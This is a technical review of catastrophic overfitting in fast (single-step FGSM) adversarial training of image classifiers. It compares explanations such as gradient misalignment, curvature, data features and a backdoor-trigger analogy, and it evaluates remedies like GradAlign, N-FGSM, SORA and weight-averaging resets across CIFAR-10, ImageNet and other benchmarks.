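One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The standard version has a weight of 8 at the centre and −1 at the eight surrounding pixels. Its output is 0 on a patch of constant brightness. Adding random changes of up to 10/255 to each pixel gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with less than 0.01 for a filter that averages the nine pixels.

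This sensitivity matters because of the ReLUs. On a clean image, the filter's output was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLUs were closed. After the addition of random noise, nearly half were open. For a network with a single filter and equal outgoing weights, alignment is

(share of ReLUs open at both points) / √(share open at the image × share open at the noisy point)

Suppose 2% of the ReLUs are open on the clean image, 50% are open on the noisy one, and 1% are open on both. The alignment is then 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1. Most of the gradient at the noisy image comes from positions that contribute nothing to the gradient at the clean image.

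After the collapse, the filter kept its direction but grew much larger, as did its outgoing weights. Setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This shows that one filter was responsible for nearly all of the nonlinearity in the collapsed network. Training without that filter might still have collapsed, since another filter might have taken its place. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

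### Curvature and features in the data

None of this explains why training produces such a filter. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause in the data. They added a fixed pattern to every CIFAR-10 image according to its class, raising or lowering each pixel value by β. The patterns identify the class perfectly and are easy to learn, but they overlap with the broad, smooth variations of natural images.

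At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 did not collapse. With the patterns, the result depended on their strength:

- If β was much smaller than ε, training ignored the patterns and robust accuracy stayed about the same.
- If β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed.

To find out which information a network used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested it on images without patterns and on images with the pattern of a wrong class. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, the network from ordinary training relied only on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network combined them with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also combined the two until training collapsed at about epoch 8, after which it relied only on the patterns.

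The researchers measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. An exact Hessian does not capture the bends in a ReLU network, so the measure is more useful for comparing networks than for predicting the loss. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it jumped at the collapse and ended 100 times higher. The same two phases occurred on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

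They then removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns. Training no longer collapsed at any of the combinations of β and ε they had tried earlier, and curvature stayed low. Their explanation is that robust classification required the network to combine easy features with harder ones, which made it more nonlinear. The added curvature made FGSM ineffective during training, so the network could fit the data with the easy features alone.

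These experiments changed the data directly, and they establish that the data can determine whether a run collapses at a given ε. The conclusion is less certain for natural images, because nobody has identified the corresponding features in them. Filtering out the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at ε = 8/255, where robust accuracy was 47.0% instead of 0%, but it did not prevent the collapse at 16/255.

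### The collapse batch by batch

Pan repeated plain FGSM training at 8/255, saving the network every 25 to 100 batches, and found that the steep fall in PGD accuracy took 75 batches. The collapse looks instantaneous in most studies because they measure robustness once per epoch.

The cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robust accuracy dropped only after this decline. Across the 100 batches that contained the drop, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

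Images failed at different times. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. On these images, the correct class tended to score only slightly higher than the others. Images failed in a similar order in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

Pan saved both the current weights and a running average of them that reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. On the nearly flat paths described earlier, from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, robustness fell mostly in the last 20% to 40%. Pan attributes the weights' movement along these paths to noise in the gradients.

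The flat paths were measured, but the role of noise was inferred, and the inference has two weaknesses. First, Pan argues that averaging removes random drift, but the average position of a random walk still has about a third of the variance of its end point. Second, Pan states that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually moves the average too. The flat paths come from this kind of training, so they cannot show that the weights arrived where they did by chance.

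The averaged weights stay robust partly because they lag behind the current weights. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the *FastAT Benchmark*, the averaged weights collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven runs they never collapsed, which the lag alone does not explain.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, to continue training from the averaged weights. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and in the first epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6.

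The reset barely improved plain FGSM training, which reached 38.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.3% in the benchmark without a reset. Pan therefore applied the reset to a single-step method with two added penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.10% for the best earlier fast method in the comparison and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights.

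Only one of the four runs triggered the reset, so most of the direct evidence comes from that run, which finished at 50.6%. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run then finished at 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, chosen with knowledge of when the run would collapse, also worked, and the run finished at 50.0%.

In the other collapse without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the reset rule would not have triggered. The same random seed happened to train normally with the rule in place. Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method scored 27.15%, and the reset never triggered, so that score is due to the penalties.

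### The comparison with backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to assign any image containing it to a chosen class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak triggers. FGSM computes each perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. On their account, the collapsed network has a separate pathway that responds to this information.

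A collapsed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 classified 39.4% of clean test images correctly and 47.4% of FGSM-perturbed ones, so the perturbations raised its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they lowered it, with corresponding figures of 80.8% and 76.6%. These experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

To test whether class-wide triggers exist, Zhao and colleagues added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With this term, CIFAR-10 training with a random start gave 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0%. The result is weaker evidence for such triggers than they claim, because many unrelated changes to training also prevent the collapse. The term as printed also depends on the weights only through the sign of the gradient. The sign's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the formula does not explain how the term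 changes training. A more direct test would add the average perturbation for one class to images of other classes and count how many the network assigns to the first class.

Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had a few convolutional weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept all three test runs stable, with 36.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, whereas an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights did not. One epoch of training on clean images could also restore a collapsed network. They warn that the collapse tends to return afterwards, although in their tables it returned only in variants that retrained some layers but not others.

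### Where the explanations conflict

Much of this describes one event at different levels, and all of these accounts can be true of the same run. Low gradient alignment, high curvature and disagreement between FGSM and PGD all mean that the input gradient changes quickly within the perturbation ball. Pan's paths show how the weights move to produce this change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a property of the data that might explain why training moves the weights this way.

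The explanations do conflict on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network takes a shortcut to easy features, the loss should fall, but Pan found no improvement at the collapsed end of the path. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results favour the shortcut explanation, since the four-filter network's FGSM loss fell at the collapse and the ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM doubled.

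Two details of Pan's set-up may account for some of the difference. The paths start from averaged weights, so they do not follow the steps the optimiser took. Training also used label smoothing of 0.4, which moves part of the target probability to the wrong classes. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over all ten classes, even a perfect fit has a loss of 1.44. A 7.5% change in the total loss could then be a substantial share of the loss above 1.44, which is the only part training can reduce.

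The accounts also differ on how concentrated the damage is. In the small network, one filter was enough to account for it, and Zhao and colleagues suspect a small number of outlier weights. In Pan's ResNet-18, restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The failure probably looks more local in the small network than it usually is, because the change can spread over only a few filters.

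Two further findings weaken the trigger account. After the collapse on images with added patterns, the network relied on those patterns to recognise classes, but its FGSM perturbations no longer resembled them and looked like high-frequency noise. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after a collapse. Any class information in the perturbations must therefore be faint, and may be a by-product of the collapse rather than its cause.

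### Runs without a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with plain FGSM at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Neither run collapsed. Robust accuracy was 42.1% and 30.6%, respectively, and alignment declined gradually. At 6/255, plain FGSM still avoided collapse and reached 20.6%, but FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the random start had instead postponed the collapse to larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this difference may be chance.

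Starting from a robust network also helps prevent collapse. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took image transformers already adversarially trained on ImageNet and continued with FGSM training on five smaller datasets. No run collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255. For a Swin transformer, FGSM training took a quarter of the time of seven-step PGD training, and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was on average 0.4 percentage points lower at 4/255 and 1.4 points lower at 8/255. The differences were similarly small under AutoAttack on the two datasets where they used it, which makes gradient masking unlikely.

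Stability depended on how many weights were trained. Overfitting began at 12/255 when all the weights were trained, but training only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255, although at that budget the network was only about half as robust as one trained with PGD. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that fixing most of the weights keeps training away from the degenerate minimum described earlier. The result also fits Pan's account, because fixed weights cannot drift.

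| Single-step training | Largest budget reported stable | Smallest budget reported to collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with added class patterns | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 7/255 |
| CIFAR-10, random start | 9/255 | 10/255 |
| CIFAR-10 without high frequencies | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 6/255 | none |
| ImageNet, random start | 4/255 | 6/255 |
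| Robust Swin transformer, all weights | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| Robust Swin transformer, final layer | 32/255 | none |

These results rule out a universal threshold for ε. The limit depends on the dataset, the starting weights, which weights are trained and, according to Wong and colleagues, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs. Input dimension does not predict it either. The error bound on the first-order approximation grows with dε², which is about 83 for a 224 × 224 colour image at 6/255 and only 3.0 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, yet plain FGSM training collapsed only on CIFAR-10. There may be no sharp limit even for a fixed method, dataset and budget, since two of Pan's four runs without the reset collapsed.

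A developer therefore has to check for collapse during training. Wong and colleagues found that running five-step PGD on a single batch of training images was enough to detect it in their runs. But a PGD check can miss a collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the collapsed networks resisted multi-step PGD and failed only under AutoAttack.

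## Experiments that change the gradient or curvature during training

If curvature in the loss causes single-step training to collapse, then a shorter perturbation or a more linear loss should prevent the collapse. Researchers have tested both, and have also tried gradient penalties that don't use perturbed images.

### Shortening the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated how much a random start shortens the perturbation. For a gradient step of size α, averaging over the random start gives

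average ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)), for α between 0 and 2ε

Wong and colleagues recommended a step of α = 1.25ε, which makes the bound 0.89 times FGSM's length of √d · ε. At a budget of ε = 8/255, this is the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7.1/255. At α = 2ε, the bound equals FGSM's length and the advantage disappears. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that training collapses at this step, which is 16/255 for the same budget.

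Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. They stopped each run before any collapse and tested it at 8/255 using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Over five runs, robust accuracy averaged 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Their earlier control, which forced PGD perturbations to the corners, was already evidence against the idea that the random start works by adding variety.

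A shorter step does not remove the cause of the collapse, however, since plain FGSM without early stopping was stable only up to 6/255.

They also measured the error of the first-order approximation directly. Starting from perturbations of 8/255 per pixel, they set some of the pixel changes to zero, which reduces the ℓ2 norm but keeps the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. On 512 images, the error depended strongly on the ℓ2 norm in both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network. It was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners with the same ℓ2 norm.

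Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids the collapse with longer perturbations. It adds noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full FGSM step of ε and does not clip the result to the ball. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the mean squared change per pixel is (2ε)²/3 + ε² = 2.33ε², so the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. *SORA* reports 48.7% accuracy for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The noise itself may help by discouraging curvature, because it acts mainly through the second-order term, as in Bishop's analysis.

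### Small gradients and stable gradients

A more direct test is to penalise changes in the gradient during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds the following term to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

The cosine is the gradient alignment described earlier, with η a random displacement within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the term.

They compared it with two other terms, each also added to FGSM training. One was the squared gradient norm, λ‖g(x)‖₂². The other came from CURE, a curvature regularisation method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. It penalises the change in the gradient between the image and its FGSM perturbation:

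λ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂²

To see how the three terms differ in a simple example, suppose that GradAlign and CURE use the same second point and that λ is 1.

| Gradients at the image and the second point | Squared norm | CURE | GradAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length 1, perpendicular | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Length 0.1, perpendicular | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Length 1, identical | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training can lower the squared norm and the CURE term by shrinking the gradients, even if they still point in different directions, but it can lower the GradAlign term only by making their directions more similar.

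The next table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts and the same perturbation budget as in training. The standard deviations are over five runs.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% ± 0.04 | 73.76% | 0.00% ± 0.00 |
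| FGSM + squared gradient norm | 77.47% | 46.69% ± 1.27 | 56.44% | 13.64% ± 11.2 |
| FGSM + CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% ± 0.21 | 62.39% | 25.38% ± 0.29 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% ± 0.24 | 58.46% | 28.88% ± 0.70 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% ± 0.79 | 60.28% | 33.24% ± 0.52 |

At 8/255, all three terms prevented the collapse, so a penalty on gradient size was enough. At 16/255, the gradient-size penalty was no longer reliable. Its mean of 13.64% had a standard deviation of 11.2, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. CURE and GradAlign, which compare gradients at two points, gave stable results. A small gradient at the image does not limit the gradient elsewhere in the ball, and the gradient can change more across a larger ball.

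This experiment penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, whereas in theory the penalty for an ℓ∞ attacker is the unsquared ℓ1 norm. It is therefore not an exact test of the dual-norm penalty, although ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties behaved almost identically at small budgets in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

Stable gradients alone do not make a model robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign on clean images, without FGSM, robustness did not improve significantly. The first-order theory predicts this, because a linear score can have perfectly aligned gradients and still be steep enough for an attacker to change its decision easily. GradAlign reduces the error of the first-order approximation, and FGSM training then reduces the gradient norm.

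Several further results support the view that misaligned gradients cause the collapse:

- The effect depends on the strength of the term. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, some or all runs collapsed when λ was small, and λ = 2 worked best. Much larger values slowly lowered robust accuracy.
- GradAlign also prevented the collapse at 24/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, however, clean accuracy was only 23.1% and accuracy under 50-step PGD was 12.9%.
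- GradAlign did not help where FGSM training was already stable. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 30.5% with it and 30.6% without it.
- Two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, which often collapsed, improved from 9.9% to 29.8% under 50-step PGD.

But preventing the collapse did not fully restore robustness. On SVHN at 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 42.1% under 50-step PGD, while ten-step PGD training reached 52.1%. On CIFAR-10, the GradAlign network's accuracy fell from 47.6% under PGD to 44.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see the same tendency at both budgets, but the eight-point fall at 16/255 is well above the two or three points they describe as usual at 8/255. PGD therefore considerably overstates the network's robustness at 16/255.

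GradAlign also makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because it needs double backpropagation. At 8/255, two-step PGD training reached 48.4% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, slightly higher than FGSM with GradAlign. GradAlign's results are therefore more useful as evidence about what causes the collapse than as a reason to prefer it at this budget.

### Penalties without adversarial inputs

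Older methods were meant to replace adversarial training with a penalty on clean images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite 36.3% accuracy for CURE alone on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. When they combined CURE with FGSM, they obtained 47.25% under a stronger attack. The local linearisation method of Qin and colleagues searches the ball for the point where the first-order approximation is worst and penalises the error there. With a two-step search and a larger network, it reached 44.5% at the same budget under MultiTargeted, an attack designed to push the image towards each wrong class.

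Finlay and Oberman had made gradient penalties cheaper in 2019 by replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference. Even so, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues judged in 2024 that earlier work on such penalties had been inconclusive or had given poor results on large datasets such as ImageNet. Their own experiment used a simple form of the penalty:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

Training started from a pretrained Swin transformer and ran for 100 epochs on clean ImageNet images. It used ε = 4/255, with the constant σ = 0.225 converting this budget to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The network scored 51.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for three-step PGD training, or 92% of that score.

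On eight graphics processors, one batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with three-step PGD training. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. The researchers count five passes through the network for the penalty, eight for three-step PGD and two for ordinary training. Plain FGSM training would need four by the same count, so the penalty takes less computation than multi-step training but more than single-step training.

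Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's success to the network's smooth activation functions. In further experiments with ResNet-50, they found that its effectiveness depended critically on this smoothness, which ReLUs lack. A likely reason is that the penalty, which is computed at the original image, cannot reduce the slope that an inactive ReLU would add if a tiny change to the image activated it. A smooth unit that is nearly inactive still contributes a little to the gradient, so the penalty can reduce its effect before an attacker exploits it. This difference may explain part of the gap between these results and older ones.

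The comparison does not show that a penalty would work equally well at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which is twice as large.

In another experiment, they trained a network to concentrate its input gradients on the edges of objects and shapes in the image, without penalising the gradient norm. Robustness improved significantly, so an explicit norm penalty is not the only way to make a network more robust by training on clean images.

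### Changing the attack norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from the observation that single-step training collapses under an ℓ∞ budget but not under an ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125). However, FGSM at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 14 times the ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 run could have been stable because its perturbations were shorter.

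The same problem affects their tests of intermediate norms. They trained a WideResNet with the general ℓp perturbation at ε = 8/255. Training was prone to collapse when p was 32 or more, while lower values were stable but gave less robustness against ℓ∞ attacks. If all gradient entries have similar sizes, an ℓp perturbation changes each pixel by about ε · d^(−1/p). For CIFAR-10, this is 6.2/255 at p = 32 and 4.8/255 at p = 16. Lowering p therefore also shortens the step, and the step at p = 32 is close to the 6/255 limit that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for plain FGSM.

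To choose p automatically, Mehouachi and Jabari measure how widely the gradient is spread over the pixels:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

This participation ratio is 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero gradient entry and d if all entries have the same size. For the earlier example g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), it is about 2. The cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is √(PR₁/d), so the angle between them grows as the gradient becomes concentrated in fewer pixels. FGSM then changes many pixels that add to the length of the perturbation but hardly raise the linearised loss. In their experiments, PR₁ dropped sharply when training collapsed.

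Their method lowers p enough to keep the perturbation closer to the gradient's direction than FGSM would be. It uses the dual exponent

q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH

where τ is the smallest cosine allowed. ΔH is the average of ln|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus its unweighted average. For CIFAR-10, they set τ so that the angle to the gradient is 1% smaller than FGSM's. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, ΔH is ln 2 and the rule gives a p of about 140. Each pixel then moves by about 7.6/255, so the method stays close to FGSM unless the gradient's distribution changes.

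The results depend heavily on the attack used for testing. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 50-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 50-step PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive ℓp | 51.3% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| N-FGSM | 49.5% | 41.7% | 25.1% | 22.5% |

At 16/255, the adaptive method leads by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. The figures for the two attacks probably come from different networks, because FGSM with a random start scores 0.0% under PGD at 8/255 but 35.8% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. The AutoAttack comparison is more reliable, and it shows a modest advantage.

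On ImageNet at 6/255, the adaptive method reached 19.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and 0.1% for plain FGSM. The plain FGSM figure comes from de Jorge and colleagues and conflicts with the stable run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported at the same budget. Training on ImageNet can therefore collapse even without a random start.

### Choosing the step from the measured curvature

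*SORA* (the name stands for second-order adaptive) estimates where the loss peaks along the FGSM direction and sets the step size accordingly. The slope of the loss in this direction is ‖g‖₁ at the starting point. After a step of size α, the slope is sign(g) · g′, where g′ is the gradient at the new point. If the slope changes at a constant rate, as in a quadratic loss, it reaches zero at a step size of

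α / (1 − r), where r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

For example, if a step of 4/255 halves the slope, r is 0.5 and the loss peaks at 8/255. If the slope has not fallen, the loss has no peak ahead and the method takes the longest allowed step.

Training already computes most of g′ when it updates the weights on the perturbed image, so the estimate adds almost no computation, but the method uses a running average of r from previous batches and applies one maximum step size to the whole batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a fixed value of 0.02 and caps the result at 2ε. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum. Because of these changes, the method is a heuristic based on the quadratic formula rather than an exact application of it.

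The cosine between g and g′ also gives a warning of collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment fell at about the same time, but measuring it requires an extra gradient computation.

On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its cap for almost the whole run, so the curvature estimate had little influence. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, SORA's accuracy was 48.6% and N-FGSM's was 48.7%. At 16/255, SORA's was 27.1% and N-FGSM's was 29.2%, although SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

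The curvature estimate mattered more on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images, where the method kept adjusting the step. At 8/255, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.9%. Removing parts of the method showed which ones were responsible:

| SORA on PathMNIST, 8/255 | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes for each pixel | 45.4% |
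| With the step size clamped | 34.1% |
| Without the curvature-based step size | 17.2% |

In this table, randomising the step for each pixel made almost no difference, but adapting the step to the loss made a large difference. These results agree better with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's conclusion that variety in the perturbations is not the main factor than with the paper's argument that networks overfit to a fixed perturbation size and that variety helps prevent this.

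Tuning N-FGSM by hand gave a similar result. Halving its FGSM step raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. A step size that works for one dataset can be too small for another, which is a good reason to adapt it during training.

*SORA* also reports that GradAlign failed on PathMNIST. With λ between 0.2 and 1, its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 never exceeded 8.7%. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used a λ of 2.5 on SVHN at that budget, so the search may have stopped at too small a λ.

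### Comparing the remedies under one protocol

Most of these papers use different networks, schedules and attacks, but Pan and Yao's benchmark removes many of those differences. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Pan and Yao do not state the perturbation budget, but it may be 8/255, because Pan's runs at that budget in a similar set-up gave plain FGSM almost the same score on CIFAR-10.

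| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 2,943 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |

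The benchmark's choice of checkpoint hides late collapses, but GradAlign still beat plain FGSM by almost 11 points on CIFAR-10. It therefore did more than preserve a network that FGSM would have produced anyway before collapsing. N-FGSM was about as robust in roughly a third of the time, so an explicit alignment term is a slow way to obtain this benefit.

LIET, the most robust single-step method in the table, works by removing label information during training. It does not target curvature directly, so its success is little evidence about whether curvature causes the collapse. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, but they ran all the methods in the same code.

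ELLE penalises departures from local linearity at sampled points, but its results suggest that such a penalty may not prevent gradient masking. Its three CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 25.3 points under AutoAttack. If two of the runs scored about the same, those two reached about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for 50-step PGD gives about 52% for the two similar runs and 37% for the third. The third network's much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack would be a sign of gradient masking.
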